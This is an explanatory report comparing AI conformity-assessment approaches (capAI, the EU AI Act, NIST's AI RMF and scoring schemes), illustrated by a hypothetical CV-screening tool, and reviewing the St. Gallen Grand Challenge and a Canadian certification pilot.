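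The choice of measure can decide the result of that test. Floridi and colleagues list 18 fairness metrics, leave the choice to the organisation and acknowledge that some definitions of fairness exclude one another. One metric, disparate impact, divides the rate of favourable outcomes in the disadvantaged group by the rate in the other group. If the tool shortlists 24% of women and 30% of men, the ratio is 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.8, which suggests that women do worse. Another metric, the equal opportunity difference, compares only the applicants recorded as suitable. If the tool shortlists 88% of suitable women and 88% of suitable men, the difference is zero. The same tool can produce both results when a smaller share of women than men are recorded as suitable. The zero difference is reassuring only if the recruiters who made those records judged women fairly, so the assessor should find out why the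 firm chose its metric.

### Where capAI no longer matches the law

*capAI* follows the draft that the European Commission published in April 2021. For the CV firm, its most serious mismatch with the adopted Act is in the choice of assessment procedure. One chapter correctly says that most high-risk systems go through internal control, but a later chapter and its flowchart send every stand-alone high-risk system to a notified body when harmonised standards do not exist. Under the adopted Act, only biometric systems lose the option of internal control for that reason, so if the CV firm followed the flowchart today, it would look for an outside assessor it does not need.

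| Subject | capAI, from the 2021 draft | The law now |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III systems that pose no significant risk | No exception | Article 6(3) exempts some of them |
| Contents of Annex I | AI techniques | EU product laws |
| Maximum fine for breaking the rules on data | €30 million or 6% of turnover | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Validity of a notified body's certificate | Five years | Four years for Annex III systems, five for products |
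| Registration in the EU database | Article 51 | Article 49 |
| Transparency duties for chatbots | Article 52 | Article 50 |

The duty behind item 11 has also changed. The draft required data to be representative, free of errors and complete, a standard hardly any real dataset could meet. The adopted text added "sufficiently" and "to the best extent possible", and tied the standard more closely to the system's purpose. The five checks in item 11 are still useful, but the assessor now has to judge whether the data is good enough for that purpose.

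Anyone using the protocol today therefore needs a newer source for the legal rules. Serban and colleagues worked from the final 2024 text. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) examines the procedures in the adopted Act and how the choice between them affects the requirements for assessment bodies. Most of the 40 items remain usable because they concern good software development practice and do not cite particular articles, but this also means an assessor cannot tell from an item whether failing it breaks the law.

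### Protocols that came later

The PIO model, developed by the Observatory for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (OEIAC) at the University of Girona in Catalonia, solves that last problem. PIO stands for principles, indicators and observables, according to the Catalan network Punt TIC. The original version dealt with the ethical use of data and AI. In 2024, after the EU had adopted the AI Act, OEIAC introduced a version on obligations and rights and designed others for health and education. The University of Girona credits the accompanying report to Lillo, Brufau and Sabater (2025).

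OEIAC's *El Model PIO (Principis, Indicadors i Observables) sobre Obligacions i Drets* describes the tool as a free self-assessment checklist in four languages that also helps an organisation work out its system's level of risk, as online compliance checkers do. A presentation for users, OEIAC's *Model PIO* (2025), shows a legal reference and an example with each question. After a preliminary assessment and the main questions, the organisation receives its overall results, a risk matrix and a list of points to improve. If the CV firm does badly on a question, it can look up the relevant rule straight away. However, the organisation answers for itself, and the legal reference does not confirm that its answers are true.

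Thelisson and Verma (2024), in *Conformity assessment under the EU AI act general approach*, present careAI, a set of three online questionnaires. The first covers the seven requirements for trustworthy AI that a European Commission expert group set out in 2019, including human oversight. The second covers quality management, which, like human oversight, is missing from the items in capAI. The third covers a company's wider digital responsibility. careAI gives an organisation a score for each dimension, a chart of its strengths and weaknesses, and an overall grade, with A as the best.

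The scores are weighted means. If sᵢ is the score on question i and wᵢ is its weight, the result is S = Σwᵢsᵢ / Σwᵢ. A single score makes organisations easy to compare, but it also lets strong answers offset a failure. Suppose the CV firm answers ten questions of equal weight, scoring 1 on nine and 0 on representative data. Its result is 9/10, or 90%. If the data question counts three times as much as each of the others, the firm still scores 9/12, or 75%. Under the Act, however, a system that fails Article 10 is unlawful no matter how good its documentation is. An assessor who uses a score should therefore also report the result for each legal requirement separately.

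Thelisson and Verma do not describe the tool further, citing trade secrets, so outsiders cannot check its questions or weights. They report that researchers tested the method on several projects at EPFL, a Swiss university, but do not give the results. Thelisson also works for the AI Transparency Institute, which makes the tool. Like capAI, the paper predates the final Act. It follows the version that EU governments agreed on in November 2022.

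*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest link between a legal duty and a test. It adds quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping to the seven requirements used in careAI, then divides the resulting 11 requirements into 48 smaller ones and attaches 66 activities for verifying them. Each activity is either a control, which examines a process or document, or a test, which measures how something behaves. Each is also labelled by whether it applies to the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the finished product.

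For representative data, the assessor would find two activities under the fairness requirement. One is a test for gaps in representation in the datasets, and the other is a control on whether the sampling gives "balanced representation", which can differ from what Article 10 requires. A dataset with equal numbers of German and Polish CVs would be balanced, although only one applicant in five is expected to write in Polish. Balance could still be useful because it would give the firm enough Polish CVs to measure the system's errors on them. The assessor needs to know whether the firm was aiming for balanced or representative data.

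Buscemi and colleagues also place more emphasis on record-keeping that continues after the sale. Their activities include tamper-evident logs, version control, and a documented path from the original data to each trained model. With these records, the assessor of the CV tool could start from one applicant's ranking, identify the version that produced it, and find the data used to train that version.

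They tried the mapping on a system that the Swedish vehicle maker Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks on the networks inside vehicles. The table of results covers stages from the data to the finished product, but it mixes completed work with plans. Engineers had already tested the system with synthetic attacks, whereas the entry on backup arrangements is an instruction to make sure that a fallback mode exists. The table gives no measured results or pass marks, so it shows how the mapping would organise an assessment but not whether Scania's system would pass.

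The mapping by Buscemi and colleagues also includes activities that Articles 9 to 15 do not require, such as an independent ethics committee and a way for users to switch AI functions on or off, even though they say it adds no obligations to the Act. An assessor should keep these extra activities separate from the legal findings.

### Whether a completed checklist shows that a system works

A firm can confirm item 37 of capAI by setting up an address for complaints, even if it never reads the messages. Much of the protocol is open to the same criticism. For items 12, 16, 25 and 30, the respondent must confirm that the team has "addressed" certain risks or failures, but the protocol doesn't define success. For 19 of the 40 items, the evidence is a description or outline that the organisation writes itself. Only seven items (18, 20, 22 to 24, 26 and 31) require results from running the model.

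Floridi and colleagues argue that AI systems often fail because teams under pressure skip important tasks or leave them half done, and that an auditable process prevents the most common failures. This is plausible, but they report no trial of the protocol, and their 106 cases of past failures don't show whether it would have prevented them.

They also accept that an audit must examine performance as well as process, partly because a test may not resemble the conditions of later use. The items on performance in real use and on monitoring address this. However, item 8 has a weakness, because it lets the organisation choose its own criteria. If the CV firm decided that its tool could wrongly reject up to 40% of suitable applicants, a tool that rejected 35% would pass at every stage. The assessor therefore has to judge the criterion as well as the result. Floridi and colleagues suggest comparing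 a system with industry benchmarks and with whatever it replaces, which for the CV tool would mean recruiters sorting applications by hand.

Their remaining defence is that the protocol is a "playbook" rather than an answer sheet, and that the auditor must make sure the answers are adequate. That fairly describes how a good assessor would use the protocol, but it makes the outcome depend on the assessor's skill and the organisation's honesty. They concede that a company may withhold information or change a system's behaviour during an audit, and that auditors can miss fraud by managers. To discourage leniency, they propose that both auditors and system owners should lose their licences when a system fails, but under internal control the assessor may be an employee who doesn't hold a licence.

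Thelisson and Verma recognise that a provider assessing itself has a conflict of interest and may not want to disclose everything. They suggest that regulators and auditors could use the same questionnaires to examine an organisation. This would help only if the regulators and auditors could see how the scores work and check the answers against other evidence.

The division into controls and tests is the best of the three replies. Buscemi and colleagues treat the two as complementary: controls show who did what, and tests provide evidence of how the system behaves. But only 13 of the 66 activities in their mapping are tests, and several of those just check that a test took place. For stress testing, the assessor determines whether someone has exposed the system to extreme conditions, so a report showing that the system failed under them would satisfy the wording. Buscemi and colleagues deliberately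 leave the details to the mapping's users, so the assessor must still decide what counts as a pass.

The objection therefore applies only to positive answers. The 40 confirmed items are only weak evidence that the tool treats people fairly, but a missing answer is good evidence of a breach. If the CV firm cannot produce any comparison for item 11, it cannot show that it meets Article 10, and its Annex IV file is also incomplete.

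Assessors can make the positive answers stronger evidence by requiring a result for each item. For item 11, the project manager would state which groups of applicants are too small to test. For item 34, on monitoring, the team could feed the tool a batch of CVs from an unfamiliar industry and check whether the system raises an alert. For item 37, the assessor could submit a complaint and time the reply. Doing this for all 40 items would take too long, so the assessor should start where a mistake would hurt applicants most. For the CV tool, that means the data, the error rates for different groups, and whether recruiters can overrule the ranking in practice. The assessor would have to add the question about overruling to the protocol.

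## How can a system be assessed against NIST's framework, which sets no pass mark?

The AI RMF contains no legal duties, so someone has to decide before the assessment which parts of the framework apply to the system and how strong the evidence for each part must be. The assessor then judges the evidence against those choices. A good result shows that a firm has done what it set out to do, but its aims may have been modest.

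### Functions, categories and subcategories

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the framework's four functions into 19 categories, and those into 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes an outcome, such as Map 1.5, "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented."

| Function | Categories | Subcategories | Subject | Example for the CV tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 6 | 19 | Policies, responsibilities, training, suppliers | 2.1: staff know who is responsible for the tool's risks |
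| Map | 5 | 18 | Purpose, setting, possible harms | 5.1: the firm estimates how likely and how harmful wrongful rejections are |
| Measure | 4 | 22 | Tests and monitoring | 2.11: the firm tests for bias and documents the results |
| Manage | 4 | 13 | Decisions about risks, response to incidents | 2.4: someone has the authority and the means to switch the tool off |

According to NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, Govern applies to the whole organisation, while the other three functions can apply to a particular system. If the CV firm sold three products, an assessor could examine the 19 Govern subcategories once and the other 53 for each product.

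The functions also depend on one another. Under Map, the firm works out who could be harmed and makes a first decision on whether to go ahead. Under Measure, it tests for the risks it found, starting with the most significant, and records any that it cannot measure. Under Manage, it decides what to do about all of these risks. If the firm never thinks about disabled applicants during Map, it will probably not test how the tool treats them, and an assessor who reads only the test report may not notice the gap.

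NIST states that the framework's actions are not a checklist and lets organisations choose among the subcategories. An assessor should therefore list the subcategories the organisation covered and its reasons for leaving out the rest.

NIST offers an online companion to the framework, the Playbook, which is also voluntary. For each subcategory, it gives background, suggests actions, and lists questions that an organisation can answer in its documentation.

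### Current and target profiles

A profile describes how an organisation applies the framework in a particular setting. A current profile records the outcomes the organisation achieves now, and a target profile records the outcomes it wants. The differences between them show what work remains. NIST does not prescribe a template for either.

An assessor can use the target profile as the pass mark. Suppose the CV firm's target for Measure 2.11 is a bias test before every release, with separate results by sex, age, disability and language. Its current profile shows a single test, by sex only, so the assessor can report that the firm misses its target. But the same work would have come much closer to the target if the firm had left out age, disability and language. As with the performance criteria in capAI, the firm should set its target before anyone collects evidence, and the assessor should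 judge the target as well as the result.

Some profiles cover a whole field. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) page links to one from the US State Department on AI and human rights. NIST's Generative AI Profile, NIST AI 600-1, came out in July 2024 and covers systems that produce text, images and other content. It describes 12 risks, including confabulation (false output presented with confidence), and suggests more than 200 actions, each linked to a subcategory. The CV firm would need this profile if its tool used a language model to summarise applications, because a summary could include a qualification the applicant doesn't have.

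### What NIST has changed or added

NIST is revising version 1.0 of the AI RMF and will update the Playbook afterwards. The revision may change the wording or numbering of subcategories.

Two additions in 2026 concern testing and security. In July, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported on the AI Technology Evaluation, which uses exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas. A good grade could support an assessment under Measure, but it would not show how well the CV firm had built its product around the model. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on AI systems and the defences against them, with a focus on AI agents, and invited comments until 18 December. An assessor could use it to decide which attacks a firm should have tested for under Measure 2.7, on security. The announcement uses the term "Super Intelligence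 (SI)" where NIST's earlier documents have "AI", so a search for "AI" may miss it.

### Turning Measure 2.11 into a rating

Measure 2.11 has an organisation evaluate fairness and bias "as identified in the map function" and document the results. The CV firm could meet the literal wording by testing its tool, finding severe bias and documenting it, so the assessor needs a more specific criterion.

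The first step is to write a control, a definite practice that evidence can confirm or refute. NIST's *Measure*, the Playbook chapter on this function, suggests 24 actions for the subcategory. They include identifying groups that the system might harm, looking for inputs that act as proxies for group membership, considering disability in bias tests, and deciding in advance what to do if the differences are too large. The firm could combine several of these:

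> Before each release, the firm measures how often the tool rejects suitable applicants, by sex, age, disability and language of the CV. If the rate for any group is more than five percentage points above the rate for other applicants, the firm withholds the release until it has found and corrected the cause and repeated the test.

The firm set the five-point limit itself. The Playbook tells organisations to define acceptable differences in line with their policies, business requirements, the law and ethical standards, but gives no figure. A limit of zero would be unrealistic, since NIST accepts in its 2022 guidance on bias that no AI system can be entirely free of the risk of bias. But a firm could use "business requirements" as an excuse for a generous limit shortly before a launch, so the assessor should ask who chose the number, when and why.

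Next comes the evidence request. Bhaladhare (2026), in *AI Security Compliance and Risk Assessment Framework for Large Language Model Systems*, a master's thesis at the University of Washington, recommends asking for named documents rather than general practices, so that a failure to produce one is itself a finding. For this control, the assessor could ask for:

- the test report on the version for sale, with the number of suitable applicants in each group and the number wrongly rejected
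- the decision that set the limit, with its date and the name of the person who approved it
- the list of groups drawn up under Map, and the reasons for leaving any out
- a record of what the firm did the last time a result exceeded the limit.

The last step is the rating. Bhaladhare scores each control from 0 to 5 according to the evidence for it. Her scale would apply to the bias test like this:

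| Score | Evidence required | What the CV firm might have |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No test |
| 1 | A verbal claim | A data scientist's assurance that the team checks for bias |
| 2 | A partial or one-off effort | A spreadsheet from before the pilot |
| 3 | A formal procedure, consistently applied | A written procedure and a report for each release |
| 4 | Measurements over time, linked to review or correction | Error rates for successive releases, and a record of corrections |
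| 5 | Automated monitoring and improvement over several periods | An automatic test of every version, and differences that have narrowed |

Suppose the firm's final test includes 330 suitable applicants over 50 and 2,670 younger ones. The tool wrongly rejects 66 of the older group (20%) and 267 of the younger group (10%). The difference is ten percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5.5 to 14.5, so it exceeds the firm's limit even after allowing for chance.

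The firm may still deserve a 3 for its procedure. If it withheld the version, the control worked as intended. If it released the version anyway, it did not apply its procedure consistently, and the assessor should give it no more than a 2. In either case the rating describes how the firm manages bias, and a client who saw only "3 out of 5" would not learn that the tool rejects older applicants twice as often. The assessor should therefore report the test result next to the rating:

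> The score for Measure 2.11 is 3 out of 5. The firm has a written procedure for testing bias and has followed it for every release. The current version breaches the firm's own limit because it rejects 20% of suitable applicants over 50 and 10% of younger ones. The firm has withheld it from sale.

### Published schemes

Bhaladhare's full library has 30 controls, five in each of six areas, which she drew from the AI RMF and two ISO standards. She chose them to cover ten security risks of language-model applications listed by OWASP, a software security non-profit. She kept the number low enough for an assessment to take two to three hours. The library has no control for Measure 2.11, although an overview table lists that subcategory among its sources. The CV firm could copy the method but would have to write its own control for bias, as above.

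Bhaladhare found no dedicated subcategory in the AI RMF for three of the ten risks, including uncontrolled use of computing resources, so she built the control for each from two related subcategories. These controls are worth checking against NIST's wording before reuse. For example, she describes Govern 4.3 as covering external actors and third-party risks, while NIST's text is about testing, identifying incidents and sharing information.

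Bhaladhare tried the library on three invented organisations with weak, moderate and strong practices. An AI tool proposed scores, and two people scored the same evidence without seeing the tool's answers. The two people gave identical scores in 65 of 90 cases (72.2%). They had seen the range of scores she expected for each control, which probably increased their agreement. They still did not always follow the scale. For two controls at the weakest organisation, both gave a 3 to an undocumented verbal claim that should have received a 1, apparently because the description was specific and plausible.

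The totals are less reliable than the individual scores. Bhaladhare calculates each total by dividing the sum of the scores by the maximum possible. By that method, the moderate organisation's average of 2.20 out of 5 in the tool's assessment gives 44%, but she reports 33%. The strong organisation averaged 4.03, or 81%, against a reported 71%, and the weak one averaged 0.80, or 16%, against a reported 23%. The ranking is the same either way, but if a client had set a pass mark of 40%, the moderate organisation's result would depend on which percentage was used.

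Another scheme, *Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024), turns the AI RMF into a questionnaire and provides a way to score an organisation's answers on coverage, robustness and diversity of input. Diversity of input concerns whose views inform the work. If the CV firm's data scientists designed a thorough bias test without consulting recruiters or applicants, the firm could score well on robustness and badly on diversity of input. Bhaladhare's scale would not show that difference, because its scores depend on documents, measurements and automation.

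The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body, updated its *Artificial Intelligence Auditing Framework* in 2024. The framework, which covers governance, management and internal audit, can help a firm decide who should give the rating, but the firm still needs a scale and a limit. Under the IIA's model, managers run the controls and oversee the risks, while internal auditors examine that work independently and report to the board. At the CV firm, the data science team would run the bias test, a compliance officer would check that it followed the procedure, and an internal auditor would assess whether this arrangement worked. NIST's Measure 1.3 also calls for regular assessments to involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers.

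### An audit of the frameworks themselves

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports an audit of three frameworks, rather than of any AI system. The frameworks were the AI RMF, the EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), and the AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office. Between May 2023 and May 2024, five researchers read the documents line by line for security concerns, meaning recommendations that could compromise security if an organisation followed them exactly as written.

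Each researcher worked alone before the group compared findings. They agreed closely on whether a passage raised a concern, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.84 and 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). They then assigned each concern to one of four root causes and rated its probability from 1 to 5 and its severity from 1 to 4. Four industry experts reviewed a selection of the concerns, mainly the more serious ones, and the group dropped any of these that fewer than three experts accepted.

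| Framework | Concerns | Extremely high risk | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF | 78 | 19 | 30 | 26 | 3 |
| UK toolkit | 30 | 3 | 16 | 11 | 0 |
| ALTAI | 28 | 0 | 17 | 10 | 1 |

These counts come from the paper's text, but one of its tables swaps the figures for NIST and ALTAI. The paper's table of metrics labels the NIST document as the Playbook, which contains hundreds of suggestions and so gives a reader many more sentences to object to. NIST's higher count therefore doesn't mean its framework is the least secure.

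A typical concern is that NIST refers to "acceptable limits" without defining them, which is why the CV firm had to invent its five-point limit. The paper's main complaint is that many organisations treat the AI RMF as a security standard, and for them this gap is serious. But NIST could hardly set one limit for both a CV tool and a medical scanner, and the paper accepts that security was not the main purpose of these frameworks.

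Its four metrics deserve less weight than the list of concerns:

- The risk severity index is the average of probability multiplied by severity, with a maximum of 20. NIST scores 10.54, the UK toolkit 10.10 and ALTAI 9.21. If the researchers had called a "likely" concern catastrophic instead of critical, its score would have risen from 12 to 16. The alpha values do not cover these ratings.
- The compliance-security gap is 80% for the UK toolkit, 75% for ALTAI and 69% for NIST. The paper defines it as the share of concerns rated high or extremely high, but the counts above give 63%, 61% and 63%, so the frameworks hardly differ.
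- The root cause score averages each category's share of the total risk. Because the shares always add up to 1, the average is simply 1 divided by the number of categories. ALTAI scores 0.33 and the others 0.25 only because the researchers used three categories for ALTAI and four for the others.
- The attack vector index is 0.51 for ALTAI, 0.30 for the UK toolkit and 0.29 for NIST. Squaring each category's share of the concerns and adding the results gives the same figures. For ALTAI, (19/28)² + (5/28)² + (4/28)² ≈ 0.51. The index therefore measures how far the concerns cluster in one category, which need not have anything to do with exposure to attack.

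The last two metrics depend heavily on how the researchers sorted the concerns, and an "under-defined process" is hard to tell apart from an "ambiguous specification". Their view of a passage could also change. They first judged the UK toolkit's advice to consult a data protection officer unenforceable, but after talking to the experts they decided that an organisation could enforce it by documenting each consultation.

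An assessor can still use the audit as a list of vague phrases to define before rating anything. If a firm's control requires "regular tracking", for example, the assessor and the firm should first agree whether that means weekly or yearly.

### What carries over to the AI Act

A firm that has already worked through the AI RMF will want to reuse the results for its conformity assessment. A mapping, or crosswalk, shows which parts of one set of rules correspond to parts of another. NIST published an illustrative one in 2023 that covered the proposed AI Act, but it compared broad characteristics of trustworthy AI and predates the final law. For the CV firm, a more detailed mapping might include these entries:

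| Evidence under the AI RMF | Possible use under the AI Act | What the assessor still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Map 1.1: purpose, users and setting | System description in Annex IV | The rest of the Annex IV file |
| Map 5.1: likelihood and size of each impact | Risk management (Article 9) | Proof that the firm has reduced risks to fundamental rights as far as technically feasible |
| Measure 2.11: results of the bias test | Data and accuracy (Articles 10 and 15) | Proof that the training data are sufficiently representative |
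| Map 3.5: procedures for human oversight | Human oversight (Article 14) | Proof that recruiters can overrule the ranking in practice |
| No subcategory on automatic logging | Record-keeping (Article 12) | A working log |

Evidence carries over well between the two frameworks, because a test report contains the same facts whichever rules the assessor applies, but conclusions carry over badly. For example, Manage 1.3 lists four responses to a serious risk: mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting it. The CV firm could transfer the risk of discrimination claims through a contract that makes employers pay for them, and document this as a response under the AI RMF. The tool would still reject the same applicants, and the firm would still have its duties as a provider under the AI Act.

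The firm's freedom to set its own tolerance for risk causes a similar problem. The AI Act also allows some risk to remain, but the provider must first reduce it through design as far as technically feasible. An authority can then disagree that the remaining risk is acceptable. If the firm could cut the ten-point gap between older and younger applicants to three points by retraining the tool, it would have to do so under the Act, even if its own limit allowed the larger gap.

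The AI RMF addresses the law in Govern 1.1, under which an organisation understands, manages and documents its legal requirements. A firm could rate highly on it by keeping an excellent register of its duties under the AI Act, even if it failed to meet one of them.

A useful mapping therefore needs more than pairs of numbers. Saxton (2026), in *NIST AI RMF 1.0*, compares all 72 subcategories with a set of controls for organisations adopting AI. He classes 47 as directly met by a control and 25 as partly met, and marks his confidence in each match. Saxton drafted the mapping with help from an AI tool and reviewed it the next day, so the labels are one person's opinion. The format would still suit a mapping to the AI Act, with an added column for the evidence missing from each partial match.

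## What happened when experts assessed real systems?

In July 2023, teams of lawyers, computer scientists and ethicists spent two days in Switzerland assessing companies' AI products against the draft AI Act. The University of St. Gallen ran the event as a competition called the Grand Challenge. Scantamburlo, Falcarin and colleagues took part as the team Synergy4AI and describe the experience in *Software Systems Compliance with the AI Act* (2024). Also in 2023, a financial institution in Canada put one of its AI systems through a trial certification. Neither exercise was a conformity assessment under the Act.

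### The St. Gallen Grand Challenge

Thomas Burri, a law professor at St. Gallen, took the idea from the robotics competitions run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. More than 30 teams applied, and the organisers chose twelve from ten countries for their competence, credibility and diversity, according to *EU AI Law Under Stress Test* (Vörös and Boucher, 2023). The products included autonomous construction machines, a patrolling security robot and a Deutsche Telekom system that detects and blocks fraudulent calls (University of St. Gallen, *International experts test the new EU law on artificial intelligence*, 2023).

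Each team assessed four applications. Each provider gave a 30-minute presentation and then answered the team's questions for about 15 minutes. Some providers had also supplied brief documentation before the final. Each team then wrote a report of up to 13 pages, about three per application, and handed it in the next morning.

A jury of legal experts picked two finalists. Both teams then assessed another product, a Mercedes-Benz application based on ChatGPT, and presented their conclusions orally. One juror sat on the Mercedes-Benz board. The jury couldn't choose between the teams and split the prize of 100,000 Swiss francs.

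The prize shows which reports persuaded the jury, but not which were legally correct. The law was still a draft, so no authority or court had ruled on any of the products. The jury also had only a few hours for 44 reports, according to Dinneen, Batura and colleagues (2023), who competed as another team. *Regulating AI to ensure Fundamental Human Rights*, their paper, gives the number of teams as eleven rather than twelve, with four reports each.

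The teams signed confidentiality agreements with some of the providers, so Scantamburlo and colleagues could disclose only limited information about the assessments. The teams worked from the European Parliament's version of the Act, which differs from the adopted law. For example, Article 4a of that version set out ethical principles for all AI systems, whereas the adopted Act sets no rules for systems at the lowest level of risk.

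### How one team assessed a delivery robot

Synergy4AI had six members and two substitutes, with experience in law, computer science, ethics and consultancy. They prepared for six months and rehearsed on a real system from the Italian branch of a professional services firm. After the rehearsal they changed their checklist and settled who would do what during the interviews.

The team started each assessment with a card that summarised the system and the people it could affect. They published a prototype for a delivery robot, without naming its maker. Its main entries are:

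| Field | Entry for the delivery robot |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Helping to deliver products |
| Stage | Testing |
| Functions | Finding its way, recognising obstacles and pedestrians, carrying packages securely |
| Opportunities | More efficient delivery, packages that are easier to trace, less danger for workers, lower emissions |
| Foreseeable misuse | Carrying illegal or dangerous goods, surveillance of public areas |
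| Potential harm | Injuries, especially to people with reduced mobility; harm to animals; damage to public spaces; busier pavements; lost jobs |
| People affected | Customers, pedestrians and others near the robot, delivery workers |
| Risk class | High-risk, under Article 6(1) and EU machinery law |

In the second step, the team chose the risk class based on the card and its own expertise. None of the applications fell under a ban.

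The card's classification of the robot is incomplete because it doesn't record whether machinery law required a third-party conformity assessment, a condition in Article 6(1). Another assessor would have to work that out again. The classification would also have different consequences today, because the Digital Omnibus changed how the Act treats machinery.

Next, the team went through a checklist inspired by capAI. For a high-risk system, they covered the subjects of Articles 9 to 15 and spent longer on the requirements that mattered most for the product or overlapped with other laws, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). For a low-risk system, they used a smaller set of items about ethical principles.

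The team then gave each high-risk system a score in seven areas, one for each of those articles. The scale describes how far the provider's work on compliance has progressed:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Not initiated |
| 2 | Initiated |
| 3 | Underway |
| 4 | Advanced |
| 5 | Completed |

This kind of scale suits a product in development. A robot in testing could reasonably get a 3 for technical documentation, because its maker still has time to finish it. But a 4 for accuracy could mean either that the maker has one report left to sign or that the robot still fails to notice people in wheelchairs. The team therefore added a written explanation to the scores.

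The members discussed the scores until they agreed. The provider received one score for each area, which is easier to act on than several conflicting ones but hides any disagreement between, for example, the lawyers and the engineers. The published paper doesn't show how well this worked, because its only scores are invented ones in a sample chart.

The report ended with recommendations, starting with the most urgent. The team sorted them into legal, organisational and technical measures and adapted them to the product's stage of development. One published example is to design a testbed for pedestrian detection, with attention to people with limited mobility and minority groups. For the delivery robot, this would address a harm already on the card. It would also give the maker a specific task to start straight away, which a score of 2 for accuracy would not.

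### What the teams learned about the products

Dinneen and colleagues put almost all the applications they saw in the high-risk category. They also had the impression that providers of riskier products knew less about those products' risks.

One company had built an autonomous robot for public spaces. Its representative said there were no further risks to consider, because the robot could detect people and avoid hitting them. The team quickly thought of several more, such as the robot running over a pet, or losing power and blocking an emergency vehicle. It might also be worse at detecting some people than others, since the company relied on an open-source detection library that it had not yet formally tested.

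Another provider argued that its product, which included a large language model, couldn't be biased against users because it couldn't cause immediate physical harm. Several providers assumed their customers would understand the limits of AI and arrange enough human oversight, so they considered their own duties met or irrelevant.

The people answering the questions were often engineers or salespeople who knew little about compliance. In capAI, each item has a named respondent, but the St. Gallen teams had to put every question to whoever came to present the product. Some of the gaps they found may therefore reflect what that person didn't know rather than what the company hadn't done. A compliance officer might have known about a risk assessment that the salesperson had never seen.

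Even the risk class was hard to determine. Emmie Hine belonged to the LegalAIzers, one of the two winning teams. In Ethical Reckoner's *ER 18*, she recalls searching other EU laws to decide whether a robot counted as machinery and whether another product was an in vitro medical device. In the final round, her team considered whether the Act might prohibit an application designed to nudge users towards better decisions, but eventually classed it as low risk. The risk class determines which requirements apply, so an error would have made the rest of the assessment useless.

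Most assessment teams also did not report on monitoring after sale, according to Dinneen and colleagues, although the draft Act required it for high-risk systems and the providers generally didn't know about the duty. The teams concentrated on Articles 8 to 15, and monitoring was in Article 61.

Dinneen and colleagues conclude that people can assess and improve compliance with the Act, even in a two-day competition. This is true of a first review, in which experts classify a product and list obvious gaps. An expert can discover in fifteen minutes that a team has not considered animals, but needs longer to find out how often the robot fails to detect a child. The teams also had little or no test data, so they could not have completed an assessment under Annex VI.

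### A certification pilot at a Canadian financial institution

The Canadian pilot gave the assessors much more evidence. The Standards Council of Canada, which accredits certification bodies, ran it with ATB Financial, a financial institution in Alberta. The accounting firm EY assessed ATB's management of AI against a draft of ISO/IEC 42001. The Responsible AI Institute (RAI Institute), a member-funded non-profit, assessed one AI system under its own certification scheme. In *Context-specific certification of AI systems*, Brogle, Kallina and colleagues (2025) use the pilot as a case study for their proposal that third parties should certify individual systems until regulation catches up.

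The system, Next Best Conversation, suggests topics for ATB's staff to discuss with a customer. The scheme has six dimensions: explainability, data and system operations, accountability, consumer protection, fairness and robustness. According to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *First Independent Certification of Responsible AI Launches* (2023), assessors answer 89 to 100 questions, score each from 0 to 5 for maturity, and combine the answers into a score for each dimension.

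The assessment had three phases, according to the RAI Institute's *Responsible AI Certification Scheme Successfully Piloted with SCC, ATB and FAIRLY AI*. First, the institute read ATB's documentation, identified possible harms and adapted the scheme to the system. ATB then answered the questions and supplied supporting documents, and the institute asked for more where something was missing or unclear. Fairly AI, a software company, helped test the controls that needed extra expertise. After the deadline for documents, the institute scored the evidence and gave the system a provisional certification. It announced the certification but didn't publish the scores.

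The institute removed or changed about five of the roughly 100 questions, according to the Standards Council of Canada's *AI accreditation pilot lessons learned report* (2024). Some requirements had turned out not to apply to a recommender. The institute also adjusted the scores the system had to reach, because the system counted as a "low-risk, low agency AI system". It found that the scheme needed clearer ranges for performance metrics.

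The small number of changes might mean the questions were good, but the test was also fairly easy. In spring 2023, the Cybersecurity Law Report had described the pilot as an EY assessment of automated lending. Software that rates borrowers is high-risk under the AI Act, and a wrong decision can deny someone a loan. A poor suggestion for a conversation does much less damage, so the pilot doesn't show how well the scheme would work on a system like the lending tool or the CV firm's ranking software.

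The institute also had an interest in the outcome. It wrote the scheme, carried out the assessment and published an account of its success. ATB was a member and had built up its responsible AI practice with the institute's support. Two of the case study's seven authors, Ashley Casovan and Var Shankar, are former executive directors of the institute. The institute had planned for an accredited third-party auditor to perform the audit in its certification process, but this part of the pilot had no formal auditor.

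The institute did not coach ATB or Fairly AI during the pilot, which made the exercise more realistic. The Standards Council of Canada also acknowledges that the pilot had no formal auditor and recommends trained assessors next time. Its report is therefore better evidence of the difficulties of running the scheme than the certificate is of the system's quality.

In the other half of the pilot, EY and ATB found it hardest to establish whether ATB's list of its AI models was complete, a problem that assessing a single product would not reveal. Teams outside the usual technical departments may build models, and suppliers may include AI in ordinary business software. An assessor who checks every system on the list could therefore still miss some.

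EY also had to turn the draft standard into specific controls and documents before ATB could show that it complied. People disagreed about what words such as "bias" and "organization" covered, and ATB was sometimes unsure whether it needed all the listed evidence or only some of it.

The Standards Council tried to measure whether EY's assessment had helped ATB. Before and after it, ATB completed the Canadian government's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that scores a system's risks and the measures against them. ATB's score for risk mitigation went up. Comparing the scores is a useful idea for a trial, but this one involved a single company and no comparison group. ATB supplied the answers both times and had learned a lot about assessments in between. EY had also helped ATB improve, which a certification body would not normally do. The higher score could reflect better control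 of risks, better knowledge of the questionnaire, or both.

### Two more schemes tried on real systems

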